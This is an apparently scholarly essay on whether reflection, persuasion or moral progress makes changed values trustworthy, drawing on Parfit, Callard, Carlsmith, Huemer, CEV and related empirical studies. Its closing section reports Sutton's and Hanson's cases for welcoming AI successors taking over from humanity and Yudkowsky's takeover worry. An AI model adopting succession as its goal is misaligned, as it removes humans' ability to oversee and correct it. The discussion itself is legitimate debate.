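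Parfit thinks this is indefensible when the desires depend on judgements about what is worth wanting, because the young man would have to give as much weight to ideals he finds contemptible as to ideals he thinks justified. Simpler desires are different. If you know that you will like olives next year, you may as well plant an olive tree, since your tastes can change without your having been wrong before.

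But people can also expect to become wiser. Parfit says they should then give their future judgements more weight than their present ones. He adds that if you can predict a particular change of mind and believe the new view will be better justified, you have in effect changed your mind already. If you expect the change to be a corruption, the prediction is no reason to adopt the new view. Ideals often fade, and Parfit mentions poets whose selections from their own work get worse with each edition of their *Selected Poems*.

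It follows that a forecast of your future values doesn't tell you what to do until you have decided whether the change would be an improvement. Suppose two people each learn that, if they lived among the aliens for ten years, they would come to care about them a great deal. Call the weight they would then give to the aliens 100. At present they give them none. One of them thinks it 90% likely that her future self would have understood something, and the other thinks it only 10% likely. With these invented numbers, and treating a corrupted judgement as worthless, they should now give the aliens very different weights:

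0.9 × 100 = 90

0.1 × 100 = 10

A robust realist can treat the 90% and the 10% as probabilities that the future self would be detecting a value that was already there. A volitional theorist has to treat them as probabilities that the change of mind would be of the right sort, so she needs to know which sort is right.

Unlike someone who foresees an ordinary change of opinion, Joe can't change his mind in advance about the mirrored machines, because he can't form the thought that Galaxy Joe has about them. He can believe at most that something about them is important. He could act on that belief only if he had some reason to trust Galaxy Joe, much as a patient who trusts a doctor takes a drug without knowing how it works.

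Parfit's best-known example of predicted corruption is a young nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will automatically give the land away and that can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse, even if he begs her. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think of the man who asks her to break the promise as merely his "corrupted later self".

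In middle age he does ask her. Parfit contrasts him with someone who has made you promise never to give him cigarettes. You can ignore the smoker's begging because addiction clouds his judgement. But the Russian is of sound mind, and we normally think that such a person can release us from a promise we made to him. Parfit suggests that if the wife feels her husband can't release her, it is because she made the promise to the young man she married, and she feels that he no longer exists.

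Parfit is mainly interested in what this tells us about personal identity. *Parfit and the Russians* (1989), a reply to him, argues that matters are more complicated than he thought and that his view might be much harder to live by than he allows. The example also makes it easy to assume that the young man is right. Suppose he had instead been a proud landowner who feared that he might one day pity the peasants, and had made his wife promise never to let him give anything away. If he came to her at fifty, ashamed of how his family had lived, few of us would want her to hold him to the promise. The two cases have the same structure, and the older man in each would say that he had grown up, but we tend to regard only the first man's change as corruption.

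### Learning to love a kind of music

The philosopher L. A. Paul, in her book *Transformative Experience* (2014), asks how anyone could rationally choose to become a vampire. Suppose all your friends have done it, and they say it is wonderful but you can't understand what it is like until you try. Such a choice is transformative in two ways. It would teach you what an experience is like, which you could not learn any other way, and it would change what you care about. Her main real-life example is having a first child.

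Paul argues that you can't make such a choice in the ordinary way, by imagining how each future would feel and picking the one you prefer. You don't know what being a vampire would feel like, and afterwards you would judge it by a vampire's preferences. She suggests that you can instead decide whether you want to discover what it is like and who you would become. That is a sensible thing to want, and it could be a good reason to live among the aliens. But the reason is curiosity, which would apply to some dreadful experiences too. It doesn't show that the vampires are right about how good their life is. Nor does their happiness with their choice, since the readers of the egoist novel are just as happy with theirs.

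Agnes Callard's book *Aspiration* (2018) is about people who change slowly and by their own efforts, unlike someone who becomes a vampire overnight. Her example is a student in a music class, whom Katsafanas (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, calls Jane. Jane wants to love classical music for its own sake but doesn't yet. She couldn't say, to her own satisfaction, what she hopes to get from the class. She may have to promise herself chocolate for listening a bit longer. Another review, The Philosophers' Magazine's *Aspiration*, describes such a learner working to keep herself awake at symphonies. Brad, in the same class, only wants a good grade and would be content to get it without understanding music at all. Jane also wants a good grade, but she would turn down any shortcut that didn't help her appreciate the music.

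Jane's reason for listening is difficult to identify. If it were the value of music, she would be claiming a love of music that she doesn't yet have, and if it were the grade, she would be just like Brad. Callard says that Jane has a single reason with two sides, which Callard calls a proleptic reason. One side appeals to the person Jane is now, who likes good grades and chocolate, and the other reflects the person she is trying to become.

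In *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress* (2017), Callard distinguishes acquiring a new value from a more familiar kind of self-improvement, which serves a value one already has. She gave up vegetarianism, and even tried to enjoy meat, because her relatives in Hungary kept cooking it for her and she already wanted to be a good guest. When she went to Berkeley to study Classics, by contrast, she could have said only something vague about why, such as that it would make her life fulfilling. She translated thousands of pages and learned Italian so that she could go to Rome to speak Latin, and she gradually came to see the value of doing so. Giving up vegetarianism was like learning that the aliens love and grieve, whereas studying Classics was more like acquiring a new basic value.

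Callard also separates valuing something from believing it to be valuable. Aspiration is the work of getting from the belief to the valuing. She believes that opera is valuable, but her friends would be mystified if she travelled to Germany to hear some. Her mother, who values opera, might make the trip at great expense. Many people could easily come to believe that the alien galaxy was valuable and still feel little about it.

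Jane has more than a prediction that she would come to love music, because she already half sees something in it worth loving. If a hypnotist told her that he could make her love the hum of her refrigerator, she could be quite sure he was right and still have no reason to let him. This suggests that a predicted change gives us a reason now if we have some grasp, however dim, of what we would come to value. Joe has almost no such grasp of the mirrored machines, since he has been told only that they are a bit like happiness and a bit like jazz.

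In *Proleptic Reasons*, Callard argues that learning a new value can't be understood as satisfying the values one already has. So, contrary to Williams's view, Jane can have a reason to listen that does not come from reasoning properly from her present desires. Yudkowsky could answer that his extrapolation includes education and company as well as reasoning, so it can include the music class. He would then have to say which classes it includes, since people can learn to love many things given enough lessons and rewards.

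Katsafanas doubts that we need a new kind of reason. He used to hate running but liked being outdoors, clearing his mind and meeting a challenge. As he kept at it, running grew easier, and he noticed things he hadn't appreciated, such as the sense of control over his own tiredness. Eventually he loved running for its own sake. He had enough ordinary reasons to run at every stage, and he gained more as he went on. He doesn't find a reason with two sides mysterious either. A good tennis player wants an opponent who might beat her, and she also wants to win, so she wants a hard match. *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, another review, complains that Callard's learners are oddly joyless people who respect their pursuits intellectually but have no desire to engage in them.

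If Katsafanas is right, a new basic value can grow out of old ones by steps that each make sense to the person at the time. That would help volitional theorists, because extrapolation could follow the same steps. But a person might also arrive at egoism by such steps.

He also notices that Callard's learners always have someone to imitate. They can look at people who love music or practise medicine well and see roughly what to aim for. She doesn't discuss anyone who tries to appreciate something that nobody else values. The first humans to study the alien galaxy would have no human teachers, but the aliens presumably value their own way of life, and a patient observer might learn from them as a music student learns from a good violinist. Whether to trust the aliens as teachers is a further question, since egoists would also be willing to teach their values.

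Callard does not claim to answer it. She acknowledges that values can degenerate and says she will assume that the changes she discusses are for the better. That is reasonable in an essay about university education. But a young man who dimly admires a gang of criminals, and works hard to become as ruthless as they are, differs from Jane only in that we think he is learning something bad.

### Insight and manipulation

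We could settle the question with a test that people can apply without first agreeing about which values are good. An altruist and an egoist could apply it to the novel and get the same result. The test should exclude changes of mind caused by blows on the head and include the change caused by Alfred's discovery about his puppy. It shouldn't depend on whether the changed person is pleased.

Carlsmith considers one candidate in his 2021 essay, which came out of a discussion with the researcher Carl Shulman. We could ask whether the method of persuasion would have worked for any conclusion. If a fiery speaker could convince you of anything, his convincing you of a view does not count in its favor. The test rightly rules out the speaker and the hypnotic pixels. However, it also counts against your love for your family and home town, because you would have loved different ones if you had grown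 up with them. And it lets the novel through, since the novel's power to persuade may depend on its particular claims about egoism.

We could also ask whether people would keep the new value after learning how they came to hold it. Carlsmith's example is Betty, who is passionate about a cause but would drop it if she realised she was trying to impress her friend Beatrice. This test is often useful, but it won't help with the novel if its readers know how it converted them and don't mind. It may also be too severe, because plenty of people first took an interest in something worthwhile to impress a friend.

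Carlsmith returned to the problem in a later essay on C. S. Lewis's book *The Abolition of Man*. Lewis imagines a Roman father who teaches his son that it is sweet and fitting to die for his country. If the father believes this, Lewis thinks, he is like an old bird teaching a young one to fly, but if he doesn't believe it and just finds such sons useful, he is like a poultry-keeper who shapes his birds for purposes they know nothing about. Lewis thought this distinction depended on an objective morality, without which all moral teaching would be conditioning.

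Carlsmith admits that this is a serious difficulty for anyone who denies that independent values exist. Such a person can safely help others see what follows from the values they already have. It is less clear how she can change their basic values without treating those people as material to be shaped. She can't always ask what they would endorse, because a small child may have no settled perspective from which to endorse anything. Carlsmith thinks that adults also remain partly unformed, and that we shape one another whenever we argue, make friends or fall in love.

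He has no systematic answer, but he suggests that it matters whether the person actively agrees to the encounter, understands what it may do to her and is free to stay out of it. It also matters how the influence works. He is happy for people to give him thought experiments in the hope of changing his moral views, but he wouldn't want them to adjust his neurons directly, as engineers do with the artificial networks they train. He thinks realists need these standards too, because even if there were a true morality, it would not be all right to pin people down and rewire them until they believed it.

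These are good standards, and people who disagree about the outcome could often apply them and get the same result. But we can use them only to judge whether one person has treated another properly, not whether the other has come to see something. The egoist novel can meet all of them. You can pick it up willingly, knowing exactly what it will do to you, and put it down whenever you like, and it affects you only through reading. Meanwhile, a conscript sent to guard the alien galaxy might slowly come to understand its inhabitants better than any volunteer. The army wronged him, but that is no reason to think he is mistaken about the aliens.

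Carlsmith's own example of a Nazi about to shoot five children shows the same difference. You have no bullets, only a dart that will instantly and permanently make him kind. Carlsmith thinks you may fire it, although the man would never consent, even on reflection. The dart saves the children and makes him a better man by our standards, but he hasn't learned anything from it.

The campaigner who wants to protect the aliens could easily meet Carlsmith's standards. She could tell her audience how she hoped to change them, let them leave when they liked, and introduce them to people who had lived among the aliens, including some who came home bored and some who came home in love with the place. Her audience could then fairly say that nobody had manipulated them, but they would still have to decide which of the travellers had understood the place.

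## Whether reflection leads people to the same, wider values

The audience's task would be easier if everyone who thought about the aliens for long enough reached the same opinion of them, because it would then hardly matter which traveller had reflected in the right way. Defenders of extrapolated volition often hope for something like this, and many also hope that the shared opinion would be generous to strange beings.

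That hope combines three claims. The stability claim is that one person who kept learning and thinking would eventually stop changing her mind about what matters. The agreement claim is that different people would end up with the same values, and the breadth claim is that those values would be cosmopolitan.

Any of these could be true without the next. Bob and Sally might each settle firmly on their own idea of morality and never agree. All of humanity might agree, after a million years of thought, that only humans count. People's values could also become wider without becoming more alike. Suppose one person comes to care about everything that suffers, and another about every creature that has plans. Both now care more about the alien galaxy than they used to, but they will disagree about whether it is wrong to get rid of its inhabitants painlessly.

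### The expanding circle

The best-known argument that reflection widens people's values comes from Peter Singer, whose 1981 book described moral concern as an expanding circle. According to *A debunking explanation for moral progress* (Cofnas, 2019), Singer thinks that we perceive moral truth through reason, and that this drives the expansion. Someone who believes that his own tribe's interests matter can't find a relevant difference between his tribe and the next one, so he concludes that the neighbours' interests matter too. The same reasoning later leads him to include foreigners, and then animals.

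Logic alone doesn't require him to extend his concern. A reader of Carlsmith's egoist novel could agree that the two tribes are alike and conclude that neither matters. Something else has to make extending concern more attractive than withdrawing it, and Michael Huemer thinks it is an intuition of a moral truth.

Huemer (2016), in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, starts from the historical spread of liberalism, by which he means a broad outlook that treats people as moral equals, respects the dignity of individuals and opposes gratuitous violence and coercion. He cites estimates that 10% to 30% of people in primitive societies were killed by other people. In Europe, the murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today. Every country has outlawed slavery, nearly all of them within the past two centuries. No country in 1800 was a genuine democracy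 by modern standards, and about half are democratic now. Most of the world has abolished torture as a method of investigation. Women began to get the vote in large numbers around 1920 and now have it almost everywhere.

Huemer argues that theories that trace our moral beliefs to genes or culture can't explain all these changes. Natural selection is much too slow, and there is no reason to think American racists started having fewer children in the 1960s. An economic explanation might work for a single change, such as the end of slavery, since industrial economies may have had less use for slaves. But it would be a strange coincidence if unrelated economic forces also made people want votes for women and dislike torture, when all these changes fit one coherent outlook. He thinks the simplest explanation is that liberalism is correct and people have slowly been finding this out.

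On Huemer's account, reformers help people find this out. At any time, a few people are slightly less biased than their neighbours and notice some of their society's errors. They rarely see the whole truth, because it is hard to think far outside one's own culture. John Locke argued that it was wrong to persecute people for their religion, but he would not tolerate atheists, whose promises he thought worthless. Once Locke's readers had accepted toleration among believers, a later generation could see that it should include atheists. Huemer thinks reformers tend to win these arguments because they are more rational than their opponents and more likely to be writers, professors or politicians.

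Huemer compares this with science. The ancient Egyptians thought that the Earth was the child of Sky and Moisture, and the Iroquois thought that a muskrat had piled up the continents on a turtle's back. Astronomers in Egypt, Japan and Venezuela now agree about the Earth's origin. He says that if there are moral facts to discover, we should expect the same pattern of wide disagreement followed by slow convergence in ethics.

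A volitional theorist can accept nearly all of this. If humans share a function that determines what they mean by "right", Huemer's reformers are people who have worked out a little more of its output than their neighbours. The history would then support agreement among humans without supporting robust realism. It is also weaker evidence for wider values than it first appears, because Huemer's examples are all about how humans treat other humans. The trend could continue until every person on Earth was free and equal without benefiting aliens.

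### Other explanations of the same history

Cofnas thinks that self-interest and empathy can explain the trend. Most people dislike being bullied. According to the anthropologists he relies on, early human bands had tyrannical leaders, as chimpanzees do, until the other members united to overthrow them. For a very long time afterwards, hunter-gatherers enforced rough equality, at least among the men. Farming then made armies and kings possible, and farming societies exterminated or absorbed their more equal neighbours. On his account, the modern spread of liberalism is partly a return to an older arrangement, as slaves, women and colonised peoples found ways to resist. As life became less violent, people also became more sensitive to violence and quicker to sympathise with others.

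If this is right, the circle of moral concern narrowed within societies for thousands of years before it widened again. It would also make people less likely to come to care about the gas creatures, which can't strike, vote or march. People may not feel much sympathy for something made of gas, with no face or voice.

Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell suggest that evolution gave humans a flexible moral psychology. On their account, people narrow their moral concern when outsiders seem likely to bring disease or take scarce food, and widen it when life is safe and prosperous. Cofnas thinks this is only a partial explanation because it can't account for the oppression of women, whom men never regarded as a dangerous foreign group. A good example in Buchanan and Powell's favor is the growth of concern for animals in much of the world, which animals did nothing to bring about.

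This theory is a problem for extrapolation, which has to imagine people in particular circumstances. If the imagined people are safe and rich, they will probably be generous to aliens, and if they are frightened, they probably won't. Most of us would say that safety helps people see clearly. But someone who has lived through a war may think that safety makes people forget what outsiders can do to them, and we can't tell from the theory which view is right.

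Wealth may explain a good deal more. *Testing Moral Progress*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, argues that the usual social-science story that growing wealth changes values in predictable ways fits the data much better than the idea that the world is slowly learning moral truth. Huemer objects to such explanations because the aristocrats of the past were rich and secure but not at all liberal. But a society's wealth can have different effects from a person's. The post points out that rich people save more than poor people within a society, although rich societies don't save more than poor ones. So a rich country may become liberal even if its richest citizens were never the most liberal people in it.

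The same post describes what has happened as "change, not convergence". Suppose we score three societies for breadth of concern, and over a few centuries their scores change like this:

Before: 2, 4, 6

After: 5, 7, 9

All three societies have changed in the same direction, raising the average from 4 to 7, but the gap between the narrowest and the broadest is still 4, so they are no closer to agreement. Huemer's evidence is mostly about direction, so it is better evidence that something has been pushing people towards liberalism than that they will all end up with the same values.

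Some existing agreement came from pressure. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill in Forethought's "Better Futures" series, cites the Mormon Church, which defended polygamy as a religious practice until the American government pushed hard for it to stop. In 1890 the Church's president received a revelation against plural marriage, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Britain pressed other countries to give up the slave trade, and Germany and Japan became democracies after losing the Second World War. The essay suggests that modern values might be much more authoritarian if Germany had won.

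Moorhouse and MacAskill also warn that, besides judging the record by the values it gave us, we notice its victories more than its defeats, partly because people who say things have got worse are often defending an unpopular view. Factory farming did not exist in 1900 and now kills more than 70 billion land animals a year, so cruelty to animals has grown along with concern for them. Someone who judged the past century only by how humans treat other species could reasonably call it a moral collapse.

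Reflection may still have contributed to these changes. Slaves who demanded freedom argued as well as fought, and their arguments persuaded people who had nothing to gain. *Moral Teleology*, a recent book, accepts that there has been moral progress and that institutions can preserve it, but attributes this progress to cultural evolution and rejects the realist explanation. Because thought, money, fear and force all changed together, we can't tell from history what thought would have done alone, which makes it hard to predict the result of extrapolation.

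### An hour on the ethics of meat

An experiment can separate them to some extent. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020), in *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, divided 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes at the University of California, Riverside, into two groups. One group read a ten-page article by James Rachels arguing that eating meat is wrong, then discussed it for fifty minutes with a teaching assistant. They could also watch a short film with footage from factory farms. The other group did the same with an article by Singer about giving to charity.

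The researchers disagreed about whether the students would buy less meat. Bradford Cokelet and Singer, who had both taught the subject, expected that they would. Eric Schwitzgebel, who had found over years of research that ethics professors behave no better than anyone else, expected no detectable effect on what the students bought.

About a week later, 43% of the students who had studied meat agreed that eating the meat of factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29% of those who had studied charity. The researchers also obtained 13,642 campus restaurant receipts for 495 of the students. Contrary to Schwitzgebel's prediction, the share of purchases of at least $4.99 that contained meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat group, a drop of roughly one meat meal in seven, while it stayed at 52% in the charity group.

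The same team repeated the study with some changes in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2023). Students in three classes, 730 in all, read Rachels, and this time only half of them saw a film. The first trial had used only vegetarian teaching assistants in the meat sections, so the second included some who ate meat. Agreement that factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37% before the class to 54% after it, whether or not the students had seen the film. For the 113 students whose receipts were available, meat fell from 51% to 42% of the larger purchases. It did not fall among 226 students who had not taken the classes, although the researchers had not randomly assigned students to that comparison group.

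An argument and an hour's discussion can change people's values and what they eat for lunch, but the effect may not last. Schwitzgebel and colleagues describe an experiment by Andrew Jalil and others with 215 economics students, half of whom heard about the climate and health harms of meat. Among those students, the share of meals containing meat fell from about 58% to 54%, then returned to roughly its old level by the end of the academic year.

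It is hard to know how much we can learn about idealised reflection from these trials. The students thought about one question for an hour or two, and their reading presented only one side, though the teaching assistants raised objections. The researchers chose the topic partly because most philosophers who write about it favour eating less factory-farmed meat, so any effect would probably go one way. No third group heard a skilful defence of eating meat. If such a defence had led students to buy 7% more meat, the trials would be evidence that students are easy to persuade, which is as consistent with the example of the egoist novel as with Singer's expanding circle.

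Rachels also appeals to something the students already cared about. He argues that enjoying the taste of meat doesn't justify the enormous suffering of the animals. Students who accept this argument, like Fred when he learns about octopuses, probably have not acquired a new basic value. The trials are therefore better evidence that humans would come to care about aliens who suffer than that they would come to care about the gas creatures' pattern.

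### People who have reflected for years

Professional philosophers are the closest example we have of people who have thought about these questions for a long time. In a survey of professors summarised in Faunalytics' *Do Ethicists Eat Less Meat?*, almost 60% of ethicists thought it wrong to eat the meat of mammals, compared with just under 45% of other philosophers and 19.6% of professors in other subjects. A believer in the expanding circle would expect this pattern. But people who worry about animals may be more likely to take up ethics, and a survey can't separate that from the effect of studying it.

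All three groups ate meat at similar rates. Schwitzgebel et al. also mention studies in which ethicists were no better than their colleagues at answering students' emails, keeping in touch with their mothers or returning library books. This matters for Yudkowsky's theory, in which an argument has to move us to act, not just to agree that something is "moral". One could infer that years of thought had changed the ethicists' opinions but not their values. A kinder interpretation is that they do value animals but lack the willpower to avoid meat, and that extrapolation would remove this weakness.

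Philosophers disagree about much in ethics, and decades of studying moral theory don't bring them all to the same one. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, a large poll of professional philosophers, support was spread fairly evenly over the three main families of moral theory, which emphasise good consequences, duties and good character. This is weaker evidence than it seems that reflection doesn't lead to agreement, because philosophers earn their reputations by disagreeing in public and rarely by changing sides. They may also agree about most cases while disagreeing about why.

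Work by Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman challenges the stability claim more directly. They gave professional philosophers moral dilemmas in different orders and found that the order affected their judgements, as it did other people's. In a later study they asked philosophers to think carefully before answering, but the effect remained. The philosophers might have forgotten an hour later which case they read first. But if reading one case a few minutes before another can change an expert's judgement about a familiar puzzle, we shouldn't assume that a million years of arguments would lead to the same conclusions in any order. An idealised thinker could go through the arguments in many orders and compare the results, but no experiment has yet shown whether that would help.

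Daniel Crimston and colleagues have measured the breadth of people's moral concern directly, by asking them to sort beings and things into circles, with family near the centre and others, such as animals, plants and criminals, wherever participants think they belong. People differ a great deal in how much they include. The measure can't by itself show how reflection would change people's concern, but using it before and after a long course of argument would be a good way to test that.

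### One brain or eight billion

One advocate of CEV has predicted in an online discussion that an AI would give the same final answers by extrapolating only the advocate's brain as it would by extrapolating every human brain.

The prediction is more ambitious than the reasons for it. The advocate would probably want the AI to take everyone else's wishes into account, and an AI that began with one brain could go on to consult the others. The universe also has so many resources that one person's selfish desires would soon be satisfied, and the remainder could go to the welfare of other minds.

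Neither reason requires people to agree about what is valuable. A fair-minded person who hated jazz could let an AI count the votes of people who loved it, and the result would be the same as if the AI had started with the jazz lovers. The prediction therefore depends on each person being fair, and it fails for a brain like Caligula's. It also depends on people agreeing about who counts as "everyone". If one person includes chimpanzees and another includes only humans, the AI will consult different groups depending on whose brain it starts with.

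Moorhouse and MacAskill are also sceptical about the second reason. They accept that rich people run out of useful things to buy for themselves, so even a weak wish to do good could direct most of their spending. But the world's billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, roughly 6% of that income. Some selfish desires also have no natural limit. Someone may want to collect as many galaxies as possible, or just to own more than a rival does.

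Moorhouse and MacAskill's main argument is that people with very different outlooks now support many of the same things, such as health and wealth, largely because these are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only getting what you want matters can both support a new hospital. If each had unlimited power, the first might aim for a state of bliss in which nobody wants anything, which the second would think worthless.

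We have also hardly begun to reflect. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare people to walkers who have set out from one spot and gone ten metres. They are still close together, but that doesn't mean they will be close after a hundred miles. Suppose two of them walk in straight lines that differ by five degrees. The distance between them is about 0.087 times the distance each has walked:

After 10 metres: 0.87 metres apart

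After 100 miles: 8.7 miles apart

If they wander at random instead, they still drift apart, but more slowly. After each has taken n steps, the typical distance between them is about √(2n) steps, which is about 14 after 100 steps and 141 after 10,000.

The comparison assumes that nothing pulls the walkers together. If every good argument moved them even slightly towards the same place, they could walk forever without getting far apart. Huemer would say that moral truth pulls them together, and Yudkowsky would say that the common design of human brains does. The comparison illustrates what happens if both are wrong, but it isn't evidence about whether they are.

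Moorhouse and MacAskill give a reason to doubt that a shared human nature would be enough to make people's values converge. Two people might reflect all the way to the same theory, that we should produce as much pleasure as possible, and still have to decide which of countless possible experiences is best, including many that no human brain could have, and what sort of brain should have them. If nothing outside their own attitudes settles these questions, it would be remarkable if they gave the same answers. Moorhouse and MacAskill call such questions "free parameters", and reflection itself involves more of them, such as how much weight to give a simple principle against a strong intuition.

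On the essay's view, realism wouldn't solve the practical problem either. If there is an independent moral truth, it may be so strange that people learn it and carry on as before. Many of us already accept that we ought to give more to charity, yet don't. The essay's example is someone buying their partner a birthday present while suspecting that, after ages of reflection, they could no longer justify favouring their partner over a stranger. Most people would still buy the present.

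This pessimism partly reflects how much agreement the essay requires. It asks whether people would create a future nearly as good as possible, so a small disagreement about the best kind of experience could mean losing almost all the possible value by one side's standards. Agreeing that an alien galaxy has some value requires much less. Two people might never agree on the best possible mind, yet both be appalled by somebody who destroyed a peaceful civilisation for its metals. They might well disagree about whether it was worth as much as our own galaxy, which is the comparison Yudkowsky makes.

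Moorhouse and MacAskill are more hopeful about trade. If most people would be happy with a pleasant human life in the Milky Way, and a minority wanted to fill other galaxies with as much happiness as possible, both groups could have nearly all they wanted. A few people who loved the gas creatures might trade for their safety. This is a good reason not to despair about the future if people disagree, but a bargain doesn't settle who was right about the creatures.

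### What "right" would mean if we ended up apart

Suppose that reflection is stable for each person and doesn't lead to agreement. Ann comes to believe that existing creatures have a claim to be left alone. Bruno comes to care only about preventing suffering, and Chandra about making as much happiness as possible. None of them has made a mistake of fact or logic, and the gas creatures are happy. The three give different verdicts on what humans might do to them:

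| | Ann | Bruno | Chandra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torture one for fun | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Kill them all painlessly for raw materials | Wrong | Permissible | Wrong |
| Replace them painlessly with happier creatures | Wrong | Permissible | Right |

The word "right" may then refer to nothing. Yudkowsky's definition applies only so far as the extrapolation is coherent, and here the three extrapolations conflict. We do sometimes discover that a word refers to nothing, as chemists did with "phlogiston". But then torturing the creatures wouldn't be wrong, and all three people think it is. One critic has objected online that "right" should still mean something even if human morality turned out to be incoherent, which seems right.

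The word "right" might instead refer to a different thing for each speaker. People once thought "jade" referred to one kind of stone, but chemists later found that it referred to two. Similarly, Ann's "right" might refer to her function and Chandra's to hers. Each would keep a full set of answers, and both could truly say that torture is wrong. But when they argued about replacing the creatures, they would be talking past each other, as Chappell complained. They could still fight or bargain over it, but neither could show the other to be mistaken.

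A third suggestion keeps the single meaning by limiting it to cases where everyone's extrapolated values agree. In all other cases, whether an act is right or wrong has no answer. In the table, torture is wrong and the other two questions have no answer. This fits the way people talk about vague words, and it would explain why some moral arguments make progress and others do not.

The difficulty is that the overlap depends on who is in it. If we add Caligula to the table, torture is no longer wrong, because he doesn't think so. Large numbers of people cause trouble even without monsters. Suppose that each person, independently of the rest, has a 99% chance of ending up with a certain value. The chance that everyone in a group ends up with it is

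100 people: 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

1,000 people: 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.004%

If all eight billion people had to agree, almost nothing would qualify. We could require only that nearly everyone agrees, as CEV does when it measures coherence. This makes sense for making decisions together, where a threshold only has to be workable. But it is much stranger to suppose that killing the creatures stops being wrong when the proportion of people against it falls from 90% to 89%.

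The formula R₀(a) = R(m₀, a) commits Yudkowsky to the second of these answers, since m₀ is the speaker's mind. The overlap between people's functions then determines how often they are talking about the same thing, but not what any of them means. If the overlap is large, ordinary moral argument is almost unaffected. If it is small, anyone who claims that the alien galaxy is already valuable has to say in whose sense, since it may be valuable in Ann's sense but not in Bruno's. People who call for its protection would then be telling us something about their own values as well as about the galaxy.

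A robust realist can say more simply that at most one of the three is right. She must add that at least two careful, well-informed people are wrong and that nothing will ever show them their mistake. Realists can accept this, but they lose the support that Huemer hoped to get from convergence.

### Evidence that could change people's minds

A better experiment than the classes on meat would start with people who disagree strongly, perhaps from several countries, and give them months of argument on every side of a question, with different groups hearing the arguments in different orders. The researchers would then check whether the groups had moved closer together, and in which direction. If the differences shrank and stayed small a few years later, Moorhouse and MacAskill would have some reason to be less pessimistic. If the order of the arguments had a lasting effect, or if a course in favour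 of narrow concern worked as well as a course against it, it would be harder to believe that a single brain could stand in for all of them.

Historians could test the rival explanations by looking for cases where argument favoured different values from those that wealth, safety and power would encourage. Huemer's theory would be more plausible if a poor and threatened society came, mainly through discussion, to protect beings who could offer it nothing. Evidence that concern for such beings disappeared whenever it required significant sacrifice would support Cofnas's theory. Animals are the obvious test because they can't organise. So far, people have been much more willing to sympathise with animals than to stop eating them.

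Even perfect agreement among humans would not decide between Huemer and Yudkowsky, because Yudkowsky can attribute it to our similar brains. Agreement would favour realism only if it included minds with a very different history. If humans and the gas creatures each reflected for a million years before meeting, and had independently arrived at the same morality, their agreement would be hard to explain with a theory that traces morality to human nature.

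## Whether a civilisation of strange minds would prove valuable once understood

If humans and the gas creatures had arrived at the same morality, each could easily see why the other's civilisation was worth having. Many cosmopolitans also want to welcome minds whose values differ from ours, and some include artificial minds that might one day replace us. Whether they are right depends partly on what such minds would do with a galaxy and whether we would find anything to love in the result.

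### The case for welcoming successors

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist known for his work on machines that learn from reward, thinks AIs or AI-enhanced humans will inevitably take over from us. In September 2025 he gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel four reasons: humanity has no shared view of how to run the world and no government that could impose one; researchers will eventually discover how intelligence works; they won't stop when machines reach the human level; and over time, the most intelligent things will gain resources and power.

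These reasons don't show that succession would be good, and Sutton accepts that some versions would be bad. He has other reasons for welcoming it. He describes a history in which dust formed stars, stars formed planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now giving rise to designed minds. It feels to him like a choice whether we regard those minds as our offspring and celebrate their achievements, or treat them as strangers and be horrified. In *The future of AI*, the abstract of a talk, he recommends embracing AI with courage, pride and a sense of adventure.

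Sutton also distrusts the wish to control the distant future. He told Patel that we should avoid feeling entitled to have things our way because we were here first, and that people who try to steer the whole future will end up fighting one another. Children have always developed values that seem strange to their parents. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports that he also argues it would be unethical to treat powerful AIs as slaves.

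In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, the economist Robin Hanson (2025) responds to a book in which Yudkowsky and Soares predict that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. As he summarises it, they argue that nobody can predict what a trained mind will want once it is powerful, and that joyful or otherwise valuable minds are so rare that training is unlikely to produce one. Hanson objects that culture and natural selection will change our own descendants too. If we divide these descendants into a small group and a much larger one, and nobody can predict what the larger group will want, the same argument implies that the larger group will kill the smaller one and that neither will have any joy, which hardly anyone believes about their great-grandchildren.

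Some people told Hanson that AIs might change faster than other descendants would. He answers that human culture also changes quickly, and he doesn't see why calendar years should matter more than the number of events the creatures live through. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Lantz says Hanson treats the fear of AI as part of a more general fear of changing values.

History gives this argument considerable force. Many Americans of 1800 would have been horrified by the America of 2000, and most of us are glad they had no veto. We may be just as mistaken if we feel sure that a machine civilisation would be worthless.

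This is a good reason to distrust our distaste, but not much reason to trust our successors. Patel reminded Sutton that the Nazis were human, and said we would worry about handing power to future humans if we expected them to be Nazis. So someone can agree with Hanson that human and artificial descendants deserve the same treatment, and still worry about both. Patel thinks parents should try to make their children honest and unwilling to do harm, but shouldn't plan their careers, and he suggests a similar attitude to AI. Sutton agreed with much of this and added that change should be voluntary.

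Hanson's optimism also depends on what he expects AIs to be like. He thinks people will design them for jobs that humans do, so they will think and act roughly like humans. He also expects laws and social pressure to restrain them as they restrain us. Such successors would be much less strange than a paperclip maximizer.

### A difference of prediction

Yudkowsky imagines how some researchers who want to control what AIs value would answer the charge of prejudice. They would say that they too grew up on science fiction in which aliens had their own perspectives and humans mistreated friendly AIs. They would be happy with a weird civilisation of non-organic beings who enjoyed their daily lives in ways we couldn't understand. But they predict that a paperclip maximizer would not create one, and anybody who understood what it did create would be horrified. On this view, the two sides want the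 same thing and disagree about what would happen.

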